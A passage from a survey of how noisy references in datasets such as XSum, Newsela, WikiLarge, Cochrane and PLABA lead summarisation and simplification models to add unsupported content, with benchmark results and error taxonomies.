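The two results are more compatible than they look. Maynez and colleagues judged whole summaries, so one false detail was enough to make a summary unfaithful, and they counted invented events as well as invented names. BART is also a stronger model than BertS2S. If the 421 false entities were spread at random across the 800 summaries, about four summaries in ten would contain at least one.

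To tell the two kinds of addition apart automatically, Cao and colleagues hide an entity e and ask how probable it is, first from the rest of the summary c alone and then from c together with the source S:

prior = P(e | c)

posterior = P(e | c, S)

In the bridge example, "six weeks" has a low prior, because a closure can last any length of time, and a high posterior, because the figure is in the article. A wrong opening year such as "1958" has a low prior and a low posterior, since nothing in the article supports it. "Jean-Claude" has a high posterior even though it is missing from the article, because the model that computes the probability has learned which Juncker runs the European Commission. A simple classifier then gives each entity the majority label of the 20 labelled entities with the most similar probabilities, also using whether the entity appears in the article.

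The classifier was 91% accurate at judging whether an entity was true, compared with 81% for a check that treats every entity missing from the article as false. But most entities are easy cases that the article supports. Among the false entities missing from the article, the classifier caught only 56%. If an editor deleted every missing entity it labelled false, about three in ten of those left would still be wrong.

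Cao and colleagues also used the classifier in training, to penalise the model for entities in the references that the classifier labelled false. With a moderate penalty, the share of output entities that the classifier rated true rose from 82.8% to 90.1%. ROUGE-1 fell only from 45.1 to 44.6, and the share of new word pairs did not fall, so the model improved without copying more. Using the same classifier for the penalty and the rating inflates this gain, but two independent faithfulness scores also rose, by smaller amounts. Doubling the penalty raised the share of entities rated true to 92.5%, but ROUGE-1 dropped to 43.0 and the summaries used slightly fewer new words.

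Cao and colleagues also trained the model that computes the posterior on CNN/DailyMail instead of XSum, and many true additions that had been probable became improbable. This suggests that BART had learned those facts from other BBC stories in the training set, so it learned specific facts from the references as well as the tendency to add them. Such facts can go out of date. Juncker left office in 2019, and a model that still gave him the title would now be wrong.

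Dong and colleagues use Wikidata to correct facts in a finished summary. Their system blanks out the summary's entities and fills them in again with the database's help. It corrected a summary that had placed the Wimblington fire in Oxfordshire. Where the right entity was not in the article, the share of matches with the reference rose from 69% to 73%. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that Wikidata can be wrong for an article's date, since it listed Joe Biden as the US president while many of the articles came from before his term. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) takes replacements from the article instead, but this is no safer, because when the article contained no correct replacement, the method turned an extrinsic error into an intrinsic one.

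The case against additions is that the source does not support them, so readers cannot use it to check them. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that fluent text makes false content hard to detect, and it treats unsupported statements as undesirable even when they are not wrong. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, propose a test in which a statement s passes if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to P, s", where P is the source. The test allows inference, so if the source gives George Harrison's date of birth and the month his first solo album came out, a summary may state that he was 25 at the time. "Opened in 1931" fails the test even if it is accurate. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid judging whether statements are true, and they treat the reliability of the source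 as a separate question.

Experiments with readers give this side some support. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested people who were checking data that an AI tool had extracted from documents. They judged the data about as well from a few retrieved passages as from the full text, and faster. When they saw a language model's explanation instead, they were less likely to notice errors. Readers of a BART summary would find no passage in the article for its unsupported additions, so they could not use the article to tell the true ones from the false ones, which make up about half.

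Later benchmarks have tried to avoid forcing a choice between the two positions. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, label an addition "benign" if the passage clearly does not support it but a reader would accept or welcome it. Models' rankings depend on which categories count as errors. On the benchmark's deliberately difficult examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came fourth of ten models when only unwanted hallucinations counted, and joint seventh when questionable and benign ones were included. Annotators found the new categories hard to apply. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.75 on summaries that were clearly faithful or clearly bad, and 0.58 when the borderline labels were included.

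In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) use a stricter definition instead of relying on the reader's taste. They call a sentence "Out-Dependent" if it follows from the document only with the help of outside knowledge, for which the annotator must cite a web page. In their example, the document says that Jack Nicklaus was the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963, and the summary says he won the Masters. Golf fans would call that a paraphrase, but other readers would have to look it up. About 9% of the sentences in their sample of language-model summaries were Out-Dependent. For GPT-5, another 6% were plainly unfaithful.

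This third category is the most workable answer so far, because readers can use it to see which sentences need a second source. The objection to true additions is stronger for training, though, than for a finished summary, which an editor can check, keeping what is right. A model trained on a reference with a true but unpredictable detail learns only that some detail belongs there. It can learn that Wimblington is in Cambridgeshire, because that won't change, but it can't learn the date of an event from an article that doesn't contain it.

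### Why XSum is an outlier

Few other datasets are as noisy as XSum. *Leveraging Entailment Judgements in Cross-Lingual Summarisation* (2024) cites earlier counts that found about 30% of summaries unfaithful in multilingual and cross-lingual datasets, and 70% in XSum. Tejaswin and colleagues' hand labels also show a much higher rate for XSum than for CNN/DailyMail. The exact figure depends on how strict the annotators are, but XSum is the worst in both comparisons.

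Much of the noise in XSum arises because Narayan and colleagues used each story's first sentence as the summary and removed it from the input, which can remove names and places that the summary mentions. Someone who asks a model to summarise a news story normally supplies the whole story, so those details are present. XSum also covers only one outlet, with its own house style. Its hallucination rate of about 75% is therefore a poor guide to summarisation in general.

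Maynez and colleagues argued instead that if models hallucinate this much in one sentence, the problem must also affect datasets with longer summaries, which are harder to write. Their argument holds for errors of understanding but not for additions. BertSum, another pre-trained model, was fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail, and by the earlier estimate only about 4% of its sentences were unfaithful. It rewrote less than BertS2S, and the annotation methods differed, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap between 4% and 73%.

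The balance between the two kinds of error also differs outside XSum. On XSum, additions outnumbered intrinsic errors by more than three to one. *HALoGEN* (2025) counts unsupported statements as hallucinations even when they are true, yet it found that 83% of the more capable language models' summarisation errors came from misreading the source and 17% from adding to it. For OLMo 7B, a smaller model, additions made up 46% of errors.

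Comparing XSum with CNN/DailyMail also cannot show whether noisy references or free wording causes the unsupported statements, because XSum's references are both noisier and more freely worded. Filtered versions of XSum, which leave out the noisiest pairs, offer a better comparison. The noise even affects the measure of free wording. A count of new words includes "Cambridgeshire" in the fire story, so some of the 36% of new words in XSum's references are unsupported facts rather than rephrasing.

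## Wikipedia and Newsela: simplified sentences that lose or gain information

Unlike CNN/DailyMail and XSum, which pair whole articles with summaries, the main simplification datasets pair single sentences. Editors usually rewrite whole documents, so researchers had to match the sentences afterwards. This matching adds its own noise, because a reference can contain information that its source sentence lacks even when the rewritten document is accurate throughout.

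### Where the pairs come from

WikiLarge is a dataset of sentence pairs drawn from English Wikipedia and Simple English Wikipedia, a separate encyclopedia for children and people learning English. Zhang and Lapata (2017), in *Sentence Simplification with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built the dataset by merging three earlier collections. Software matched most of the pairs across the two encyclopedias, and some came from the edit history. The training set has 296,402 pairs.

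Volunteers rarely write a Simple English Wikipedia article by rewriting the ordinary one, so many sentences have no real counterpart. In *Problems in Current Text Simplification Research*, Xu, Callison-Burch and Napoles (2015) checked 200 sentence pairs from one of the collections that later went into WikiLarge. In 17% of the pairs, the two sentences differed in meaning or only partly overlapped, and in another 33% the "simple" sentence was no simpler.

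"Problems in Current Text Simplification Research: New Data Can Help" proposed replacing Wikipedia with Newsela, a company that makes reading material for schools. Newsela's editors rewrite each news story at four reading levels. The first release contained 1,130 stories. The originals average 1,152 words and the simplest versions 676, with sentences about half as long.

One original sentence begins "Slightly more fourth-graders nationwide are reading proficiently compared with a decade ago", then adds that only a third of them read well and attributes the findings to a new report. The simplest version omits the report and replaces "only a third" with "few". Two of the intermediate versions add that the improvement was among fourth-graders "in most states", a detail the editor presumably took from elsewhere in the story.

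### How matching creates unsupported references

To match Newsela sentences, Xu and colleagues compared each sentence with those in the next harder version and chose the one with the greatest word overlap:

similarity = (words that both sentences contain) / (all the different words in the two sentences)

The count uses dictionary forms, so "crack" matches "cracks". Pairs had to score at least 0.40 to be kept, or at least 0.20 where the editor had split a sentence.

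Suppose an editor condenses the two-sentence article about the Alder Bridge into "Engineers closed the Alder Bridge for about six weeks because of cracks in two cables." The article supports all of it. The new sentence and the article's first sentence contain 19 different words and share nine of them, which gives a similarity of 0.47. The similarity with the second sentence is only 0.26, so the rule keeps the pair with the first sentence, which doesn't mention six weeks. A model trained on this pair learns to add a duration that isn't in its input.

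Such partial matches are common. Jiang, Maddela and colleagues (2020), in *Neural CRF Model for Sentence Alignment in Text Simplification*, had people label Newsela pairs as aligned, partially aligned or not aligned. Of the non-identical pairs that the word-overlap method accepted, only about 1% were complete mismatches, but 47% were only partially aligned. Many of these are harmless, for example where the simple sentence covers half of a long one, but others are like the bridge pair.

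Jiang and colleagues built a better matcher, which uses a pre-trained language model to compare meanings and favours matches that follow the order of the two documents. They used it to make two new datasets, Newsela-Auto and Wiki-Auto. In samples of 100 pairs, Wiki-Auto had 75% fewer defective pairs than WikiLarge.

They also trained the same models on the old and the new Newsela pairs. With the new pairs, a model with a pre-trained encoder improved in both fluency and faithfulness. Human ratings rose from 2.91 to 3.76 out of 5 for fluency, and from 2.56 to 3.21 for adequacy, or how well the output kept the meaning. But the new training set was also four times as large, so cleaner pairs may not explain all of the improvement, and an older type of network trained on the same two sets fell from 3.27 to 2.98 on adequacy. Newsela-Auto also keeps partially aligned pairs, so even a perfect matcher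 of this kind would have accepted the bridge pair.

### Insertions, deletions and substitutions

Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification*, measured how often references and models change the information in a sentence. They distinguished three kinds of change:

- An insertion adds information that the original lacks, as when "a trip" becomes "a trip to Alaska".
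- A deletion leaves information out.
- A substitution alters information, as when a shelter's 100 cats become 200.

Insertions correspond to extrinsic hallucinations, and substitutions mostly to intrinsic ones. Each kind of change has its own severity label: 0 for no change or a trivial one, 1 for a nontrivial change that preserves the main idea, and 2 for a change that loses the main idea. Another label marks gibberish. Devaraj and colleagues call all the changes "errors" for short, but accept that some of them are legitimate in a simplification.

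Three crowdworkers who had passed a test on ten examples labelled each pair, and the majority label was the final one. At least two of the three agreed on 95% or more of the pairs, largely because most labels were 0. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.64 for deletions, 0.43 for insertions and only 0.20 for substitutions.

In the Newsela test set, 31.3% of references had a nontrivial insertion and 83.7% a nontrivial deletion. The figures for WikiLarge were 6.6% and 21.5%. Substitutions were rare in both, at 4.6% and 7.6%.

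The gap between the datasets is partly due to sampling, because Devaraj and colleagues used only Newsela's simplest level, where editors had changed the most. The WikiLarge figures are probably too low for the training pairs. Zhang and Lapata say that crowdworkers wrote the test set's references by simplifying sentences they were shown. But Devaraj and colleagues mention noisy alignments in that test set, which suggests that they labelled matched Wikipedia sentences instead. Even if they did, 6.6% is hard to reconcile with the 17% of mismatched pairs that Xu and colleagues found in part of the training data.

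One Newsela pair is about parents who could not afford their son's classes at the University of Texas at Austin, which cost roughly $10,000. The simplified sentence keeps all this but adds "When he grew up" at the start, which was labelled a level 1 insertion. The phrase probably linked the sentence to an earlier passage about the boy's childhood in the full story, but nothing in the isolated pair accounts for it. Devaraj and colleagues found many such time phrases, and attributions such as "experts said" where the original mentions no expert. Stock phrases are a particular risk because even a search for the most likely sentence can produce them, as with "police said" in the earlier example.

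One WikiLarge pair comes from the terms of a licence. The original lets the reader add short passages to the end of a list of cover texts "in the Modified Version". The reference is almost identical but drops those four words, so it appears to allow additions to the unmodified version too, which the original implicitly forbids. This was a level 2 deletion. Most deletions leave a sentence faithful but less informative, but deleting a condition can make it false. A check for added words would not catch this error, because every word of the reference is in the source.

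### What the models did with these references

Devaraj and colleagues then labelled the output of five systems. Dress and EditNTS use older recurrent networks. Access, ControlTS and T5 use the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and T5 had extensive pre-training. The table gives the percentage of sentences with a nontrivial change (level 1 or 2). Judging from the percentages, each system's row is based on about 110 to 150 outputs.

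| Text | Dataset | Insertion | Deletion | Substitution | Gibberish | SARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | WikiLarge | 6.6 | 21.5 | 7.6 | 2.3 | – |
| T5 | WikiLarge | 2.4 | 17.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 34.9 |
| Dress | WikiLarge | 1.6 | 50.8 | 9.0 | 6.5 | 34.9 |
| EditNTS | WikiLarge | 5.7 | 45.0 | 11.5 | 0.0 | 40.4 |
| Access | WikiLarge | 9.1 | 40.6 | 26.8 | 1.8 | 49.7 |
| ControlTS | WikiLarge | 9.5 | 50.4 | 16.8 | 1.7 | 42.3 |
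| References | Newsela | 31.3 | 83.7 | 4.6 | 0.5 | – |
| T5 | Newsela | 16.6 | 70.6 | 5.9 | 1.7 | 38.6 |
| Dress | Newsela | 0.0 | 61.3 | 22.4 | 9.5 | 34.5 |
| EditNTS | Newsela | 3.4 | 63.2 | 8.3 | 27.2 | 36.3 |

The T5 results come closest to testing the effect of the references, because the same pre-trained model was fine-tuned separately on each dataset. T5 added information about seven times as often after training on Newsela as after training on WikiLarge, and deleted it four times as often. The two sets of references differ in the same direction. However, Devaraj and colleagues used beam search for WikiLarge but sampled from the most likely words for Newsela. As the weekday example showed, sampling can reproduce additions that a search for the most likely sentence avoids, so some of T5's extra additions may come from the decoding method.

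Noisy references did not affect every system equally. Dress had no nontrivial insertions on Newsela, perhaps because its training also rewarded staying close to the source's meaning. But it often garbled the source, and nearly one in ten of its outputs was gibberish. Substitutions were generally more common in the outputs than in the references, and Devaraj and colleagues conclude that the models introduce them. T5's low rates suggest that stronger models make fewer substitutions, as on CNN/DailyMail.

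SARI, the usual simplification score, is a poor measure of these errors. Within each system's output, its correlation with the severity of insertions was between −0.14 and 0.11. The correlations for deletions and substitutions were somewhat larger, but they were positive for some systems and negative for others. Access had the highest SARI on WikiLarge and the most substitutions, while T5 tied for the lowest SARI but had the fewest substitutions and deletions. T5 was accurate on WikiLarge partly because it changed the sentences far less than the other systems did.

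### Which changes are errors?

Simplifying a text sometimes requires deleting or inserting information. Someone who rewrites a news story for eight-year-olds has to drop details. Some terms also need explaining, as "hypertension" does for a patient, so a system that never added anything would be faithful but sometimes useless.

Heineman, Dou and colleagues (2023) judge good and bad edits together in *Dancing Between Success and Failure*. Annotators using their scheme, SALSA, mark each edit, decide whether it leaves the sentence with less, more, the same or different information, assign it to one of 21 types, and rate how much it helps or harms. Adding an explanation and removing needless detail can both count as successes.

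In one of Heineman and colleagues' examples of effective elaboration, "an exponentially decaying curve" becomes a curve that "gets smaller and smaller over time". The new words only explain the term, so a reader can check them with a dictionary. In another, the source mentions a politician's "second term" without naming him, and GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, adds the name Klaus Iohannis. This name is a fact from outside the source, like Juncker's first name in the XSum example.

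Annotators labelled the edits in 840 simplifications, producing about 19,000 annotations. Errors made up 16% of the models' edits, 9% of those by GPT-3.5 when its prompt included examples, and 6% of those by human writers. Even at these rates, 63% of the simplifications by GPT-3.5 and MUSS, a fine-tuned BART model, contained at least one error. Bad deletions made up 35% of the human writers' errors, compared with 8% of GPT-3.5's, but annotators often disagreed about them. In one case, the writer dropped the word "director" before Samuel Fuller's name, which matters only to readers who don't know who he is.

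Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor (2025), in *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification*, make the reader's needs part of the definition. They treat a text as a set of facts and ask which facts are important for the purpose of the simplification:

| | Important for the purpose | Not important |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the source | clarification (not an error) | out-of-scope generation (error) |
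| Removed from the source | loss of informative content (error) | summarisation (not an error) |

Their taxonomy has 14 error types. Some cover grammar and formatting, and others cover facts that contradict the source or general knowledge. Overgeneralisation replaces a concept with one that is too broad, and overspecification with one that is too narrow, as when "wildlife" becomes "polar bears". Overspecification also fits a Newsela reference that Devaraj and colleagues labelled a level 2 insertion, in which a street that had been "a hotbed of dissent" becomes a place for protest marches. The idiom needs explaining, but marches are only one form of dissent.

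The table separates useful additions from useless ones better than a count of insertions. It does not replace a test of faithfulness, because an important and true addition passes even if the source doesn't support it. It also relies on a list of important facts that nobody has written down. Vendeville and colleagues acknowledge that a language learner may not need a technical detail that is crucial for a non-expert, and that each audience will need its own definition of importance.

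### Error rates in recent systems

Vendeville and colleagues applied the taxonomy to 2,659 simplified sentences from scientific abstracts. Systems based on large language models had produced the sentences for the 2024 SimpleText track, a shared competition in simplifying scientific text. Annotators found errors in 69% of the sentences, but that figure includes stray punctuation and leftover formatting, so it does not measure unfaithfulness alone. Of all the sentences, 19.6% lost informative content, 15.7% contained out-of-scope generation, 13.5% contradicted the source, 11.5% overgeneralised and 22% had fluency errors.

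These rates are rough because annotators often disagreed. When five annotators labelled the same 104 sentences, their agreement on information errors, which include contradictions of the source, was 0.02 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement on simplification errors, which include losses and out-of-scope additions, was 0.26. It is hard to apply a definition consistently when it depends on what a reader needs and the annotators have no particular reader in mind.

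*Overview of the CLEF 2025 SimpleText Task 2* (Vendeville, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) reports that 17 of the 36 submissions in 2024 added whole unsupported sentences when simplifying at least a tenth of their inputs. One simplified abstract about enlarging images ended by presenting the methods as help for people with mental health problems. The overview's explanation is that a model given one sentence on its own may finish simplifying it and then continue with whatever would plausibly come next.

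Software can detect errors in simplified sentences more easily than it can classify them. In the 2025 CLEF SimpleText track, the best entry scored 0.76 out of 1 at recognising error-free sentences, but no entry scored above 0.30 on information errors or 0.37 on simplification errors. *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (2026) adds features that track how unsupported content carries over from one sentence to the next.

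One team in 2025 used no new references but greatly reduced the additions by changing its prompts so that the model would output only the simplified text. Across 9,160 inputs, extra sentences fell from 394 in what appears to be the matching earlier run to 17, and SARI rose from 29.8 to 40.9. Another team added a step in which a language model checked the output against the source and revised it, and its count of extra sentences rose from 206 to 477.

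## Medical plain-language summaries: references written from more than the abstract

Newsela references often contain extra information because software paired a rewritten sentence with only part of what the editor had drawn on. Medical references have a similar fault on a larger scale. Cochrane's writers base their plain-language summaries on a full review of the evidence, but a model trained on those summaries is given only part of the review's abstract. For the PLABA dataset, experts rewrote abstracts sentence by sentence. Comparing PLABA with the Cochrane data gives some idea of what changes when people write references specifically for simplification.

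### Cochrane's abstracts and summaries

Cochrane publishes systematic reviews, which collect and assess the published studies on a medical question. Each review has a technical abstract and a plain-language summary for the public. The authors write the summary directly from the full review and follow separate guidelines, so it can stress different points from the abstract and include facts the abstract lacks.

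Devaraj, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Paragraph-level Simplification of Medical Texts*, collected 7,820 abstracts with their summaries. They noticed that the two texts ran roughly in parallel only in the results and conclusions, and they cut each pair down to those parts:

1. From the abstract, they kept everything from the heading "Main Results" onward.
2. From a summary with headings, they kept everything from the first section that contained a term such as "found", "evidence" or "study characteristic".
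3. From a summary without headings, they kept everything from the first paragraph that mentioned a study, trial or journal near its start. They kept one-paragraph summaries whole.
4. They discarded pairs whose lengths differed too much and texts of more than 1,024 tokens.

This left 4,459 pairs. The abstract passages average 501 tokens and the summary passages 264. Only 56% of the words in the summaries also occur in the abstracts, an even lower share than in XSum.

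### "The evidence is current to"

Many of the summaries contain a sentence that begins "The evidence is current to" and ends with the month and year when the reviewers last searched for studies. The sentence is true and useful, since patients may want to know how old the evidence is. But Cochrane abstracts that include this date put it in the section on search methods, which comes before "Main Results", so the cut removed the date from the model's input.

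Devaraj and colleagues fine-tuned BART on the pairs and read its output for 40 abstracts. In every version of the model, the most common hallucination was a sentence dating the evidence, such as "The evidence is up-to-date as of February 2016." The researchers did not check the dates against the full reviews, but the model can only guess a date that isn't in its input.

These guesses are much less likely to be right than guesses at a weekday. Suppose half the references contain the sentence and the search dates are spread evenly over 60 months. The model that minimises log loss then writes the sentence half the time and gives each date the same probability. Of 100 sampled outputs, about 50 include a date, and on average fewer than one of those dates is correct.

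The decoding method probably added to the problem. Devaraj and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which at each step discards the least likely words, in their case those that together hold 10% of the probability, and samples from the rest. This removes odd words but can still produce a sentence that half the references contain. In the example, a search for the single most likely text would omit the date sentence, because no version of it has a probability above 1%. The BART model they started from may also have contributed, because it had already been fine-tuned on XSum, where most references contain unsupported details.

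Despite the new wording in the references, the model copied heavily from the abstract, which contained 95% of the words in its output. To get plainer language, Devaraj and colleagues added a penalty to the loss for words typical of technical abstracts, such as "bias", "significant" and "CI" (confidence interval). The share of copied words fell to 84%, and the reading level fell from 13.4 to 12.0 US school grades on the Flesch-Kincaid scale, which is based on word and sentence length. Stronger penalties made the output less faithful and less fluent, with more hallucinations, misspellings and repetition, and at ten times the chosen strength the text lost much of its coherence. Devaraj and colleagues give no counts, but the references were the same throughout, so they can't explain the extra hallucinations.

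Researchers have since used this corpus to test loss truncation and other changes to training.

### Matching single sentences

Pairing individual sentences from the summary and the abstract can remove summary statements that have no counterpart in the abstract. Joseph, Kazanas and colleagues (2023) did this for 7,755 Cochrane reviews in *Multilingual Simplification of Medical Texts*, using the whole abstract. Their dataset, MultiCochrane, pairs English abstracts with summaries in English, Spanish, French and Farsi.

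Five linguistics students matched sentences by hand between the English abstracts and summaries of 101 reviews. On average, 60% of the sentences in an abstract had no match in the summary, and 28% of the sentences in a summary had no match in the abstract. The great majority of these additions defined a term or elaborated on a concept. The dataset leaves out unmatched sentences, so a summary sentence giving a date should appear only if it is paired with the abstract's sentence about the search.

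For the other 7,654 reviews, Joseph and colleagues used the matcher that Jiang and colleagues had built for Newsela and Wikipedia, and it produced 60,058 English pairs. To remove bad matches, they kept a pair only if at least half the words in the simple sentence also occurred in the technical one. This filter discarded about half of the automatic pairs and 71% of the hand-matched pairs in the training set, though the hand-matched pairs were the most reliable. A good simplification can easily fail this test. For example, "Myocardial infarction was less frequent with treatment" and "Fewer people who took the medicine had a heart attack" have no words in common.

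Joseph and colleagues trained mT5, a multilingual version of T5, once on the full set and once on the filtered one. Annotators rated 100 outputs from each system without knowing which system had produced them. In the table, 0 means no problems and 2 means severe ones. The last column shows how far the output departs from the source's wording, and lower values mean more copying.

| English output | Factual problems | Fluency problems | Distance from source |
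|---|---|---|---|
| mT5, all pairs | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| mT5, filtered pairs | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Flan-T5, filtered pairs | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3, no fine-tuning on the pairs | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| References | 0.25 | 0.07 | – |

Filtering reduced mT5's factual problems by about a third, but the model's output also moved closer to the source and became slightly less fluent. Some of the gain may therefore come from copying rather than from cleaner references. GPT-3 departed furthest from the source and had the fewest factual problems of these systems, which shows that a system can reword more and still make fewer errors. But GPT-3 is much larger than the other models, so its result is weak evidence about the effect of references.

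GPT-3's near-perfect factual score of 0.02 in Spanish was misleading. Annotators rated the Spanish output as much too hard and reported that GPT-3's non-English output was sometimes just a word-for-word translation of the technical sentence. Translating GPT-3's English simplifications into Spanish gave plainer text but more factual problems, with a score of 0.44.

The errors were concentrated in technical terms. All the systems mistranslated medical acronyms. One French output rendered cardiovascular disease as "AVC", the French abbreviation for stroke. A source sentence about a contraceptive trial gave rates of 24.5 for the sponge and 10.9 for the diaphragm. Flan-T5's Spanish version changed these to rates of "respiratory assistance", with 2.4 for "the secretion of the bladder" and 10.9 for a misspelt diaphragm. The misspelt word apparently refers to the muscle, not the contraceptive. mT5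 and Flan-T5 also made many spelling and grammar errors.

Cochrane-auto, a dataset from 2024, also contains automatically matched sentences, but only from the results and conclusions. To keep more of each summary, its creators, Bakker and Kamps (2025), later assigned every summary sentence to a section of the abstract, by matching where possible and otherwise by content. The resulting dataset covers about 7,700 reviews. It keeps the explanations that sentence matching discards, but also facts that come from the full review, not the abstract.

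### PLABA: rewriting each sentence on purpose

Attal, Ondov and Demner-Fushman (2022), in *A dataset for plain language adaptation of biomedical abstracts*, avoided matching by having experts write new references. They chose 75 questions that people had asked on MedlinePlus, a US government health website, and ten research abstracts relevant to each question. The experts rewrote the 750 abstracts sentence by sentence, with the whole abstract in view. Some abstracts have more than one adaptation, for a total of 921.

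The writers could split a sentence or drop one that patients didn't need, but they could not merge sentences or move content from one to another. They replaced rare words with common ones ("orthosis" became "brace"), left out confidence intervals and explained technical terms at first mention. A reference should therefore differ in content from its source only by omissions and added explanations. The adaptations average 244 words, about the same length as the abstracts, whereas Cochrane's summaries are about half as long as the abstracts they accompany.

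These references contain some errors. One example in Attal and colleagues' guidelines is a sentence about duloxetine, a drug under study for "stress urinary incontinence". The adaptation changes this to "bladder control loss from stress". In the medical term, "stress" means physical pressure on the bladder, for instance from coughing, but most readers of the adaptation would take it to mean anxiety. This is an intrinsic error by the definitions used here. The adaptation also correctly adds that duloxetine is "a common antidepressant".

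Writers also differ in how much they explain. One adaptation defines hyperkalemia only as "high blood potassium", while another explains the condition in two sentences and adds that potassium is an important mineral. When Attal and colleagues compared annotators' adaptations with those of the most experienced annotator, ROUGE-1 ranged from 0.40 to 0.58, although both versions of a text could be accurate.

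| References | English pairs | How they were made | Known noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane paragraphs | 4,459 passages | Rules select results and conclusions | Facts from the full review, such as search dates |
| MultiCochrane, by hand | 1,632 sentence pairs | Students match existing sentences | Insertions and deletions within matched sentences |
| MultiCochrane, automatic | 60,058 sentence pairs | Software matches existing sentences | The same, plus wrong matches |
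| PLABA | 7,643 sentence pairs | Experts rewrite each sentence | Added explanations and occasional misreadings |

Better references did not stop models from copying the abstracts. Attal and colleagues fine-tuned the models T5, BART and PEGASUS on PLABA. The outputs shared far more wording with the abstracts (ROUGE-1 of 0.73 to 0.79) than with the expert-written adaptations (0.56 to 0.58), and they were harder to read than those adaptations.

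### How close systems came to human writers

*Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (Ondov, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared competition based on PLABA, held at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) in 2023 and 2024. For 2023, the organisers selected 400 new abstracts, and four people adapted each one. Science writers then judged system outputs for 40 of the abstracts. In a later round, they also judged the human adaptations, without knowing which texts were human-written.

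The judges rated every sentence for simplicity. They rated completeness and faithfulness on only three sentences per abstract, chosen for their relevance to the patient's question. Ondov and colleagues told them to compare each output with the abstract rather than with medical consensus, which can be subjective and might override a study's particular findings. The table shows the ratings converted to a 0–100 scale. Its simplicity score is an average that also includes fluency and the accuracy of explanations.

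| Text (2023, second round) | Simplicity | Completeness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, prompted only | 91.5 | 98.7 | 96.6 |
| Llama 2, fine-tuned on PLABA | 85.8 | 97.0 | 96.6 |
| Llama 2, fine-tuned with copying discouraged | 89.2 | 95.7 | 96.2 |
| Human writers, average | 93.6 | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Simplest human writer | 97.3 | 92.7 | 93.2 |
| Most faithful human writer | 89.6 | 99.2 | 99.2 |

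GPT-3.5 matched the average human writer on faithfulness. Its lead of 0.3 points is too small to be meaningful, because with about 120 sentences, lowering one rating by one step changes the score by 0.4. Its writing was slightly less simple than the human average, mainly because it left more long sentences and unexplained terms. That gap is also uncertain, because judges hardly agreed on whether sentences were simple enough, although they agreed well on faithfulness.

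The two Llama 2 rows are more useful for the question of copying. Both use the same model and references, but one version had an extra training step to discourage it from repeating the source. That version scored 3.4 points higher on simplicity, 1.3 lower on completeness and only 0.4 lower on faithfulness. The faithfulness difference is again about one step on one sentence. Among the human writers, the one who scored highest on simplicity scored lowest on faithfulness, and vice versa. The other two don't fit this pattern, because one scored higher than the other on both.

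In 2024, judges rated the output of 19 systems for every sentence of all 400 new abstracts, but there was no human baseline. The organisers stopped rating fluency because 98% of the outputs judged the year before had been perfectly fluent. The most accurate system, a small BART model trained on Cochrane-auto, scored 97.7 for accuracy but only 48.8 for simplicity. A system built on GPT-4o scored 93.1 for accuracy and 92.3 for simplicity, and GPT-4o mini, prompted with PLABA's writing guidelines, scored 94.5 and 89.1. Both were three to five points below the BART model for accuracy but at least 40 points above it for simplicity.

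*FactPICO* (2024) reports a similar pattern in summaries of medical research. Alpaca was the most factual of three language models, but it also copied the most and wrote at an advanced reading level, while GPT-4 and Llama 2 added more unsupported information. However, across all the abstracts and systems in the 2024 competition, Ondov and colleagues found no negative correlation between any two of their ratings, so simpler outputs weren't usually less accurate.

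A system with high average scores could still invent substantial content. The GPT-3.5 system in the table adapted abstracts one sentence at a time, using a prompt that listed the earlier sentences with their simplified versions. In an abstract about neck and shoulder pain after childbirth, it correctly simplified a sentence saying that the study involved 308 women, then invented the next "original" sentence and simplified that too. The invented sentence reported that 61.4% of the women had pain and listed several contributing factors, although the system had not yet been given the results.

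The system had no training on PLABA, so no noisy reference caused this. It continued the pattern in its prompt, much as some SimpleText systems kept writing after simplifying their sentence. Falcon, a small model given whole abstracts, invented many details in a summary of an eye-surgery study, including a group of 100 eyes. Ondov and colleagues present these cases as examples and did not search all the outputs, so we don't know how often they occur. The accuracy score can also miss such cases, because an invention outside the three chosen sentences does not affect it.

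### Separating restatements from explanations

The claim that potassium is an important mineral can't be checked against an abstract that never mentions it. If a summary makes ten claims that the abstract supports and adds four correct explanations that it doesn't, a score based on the abstract alone would be 71%. Removing the explanations would raise the score to 100%.

In *RELAY*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) score claims that restate the abstract separately from explanations that add background. A language model splits each summary into single claims and labels each one by type. GPT-5.2 then compares restatements with the abstract, and explanations with five passages retrieved from PubMed, a database of medical literature. Each claim scores 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. On a sample of 77 claims, GPT-5.2 agreed with the majority of three medical annotators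 91% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another.

Chan and colleagues used these scores to measure the drawbacks of personalising summaries. They gave five models Cochrane abstracts, with or without a profile of the intended reader. The profile included education, health literacy, interests and familiarity with medical topics. The table gives the average scores as percentages.

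| Model | Restatements, no profile | Restatements, profile | Explanations, no profile | Explanations, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.2 | 94.0 | 67.1 | 51.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.6 | 95.2 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| MedGemma 27B | 96.4 | 93.5 | 60.6 | 50.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 94.3 | 93.8 | 62.8 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 91.9 | 86.5 | 59.6 | 45.6 |

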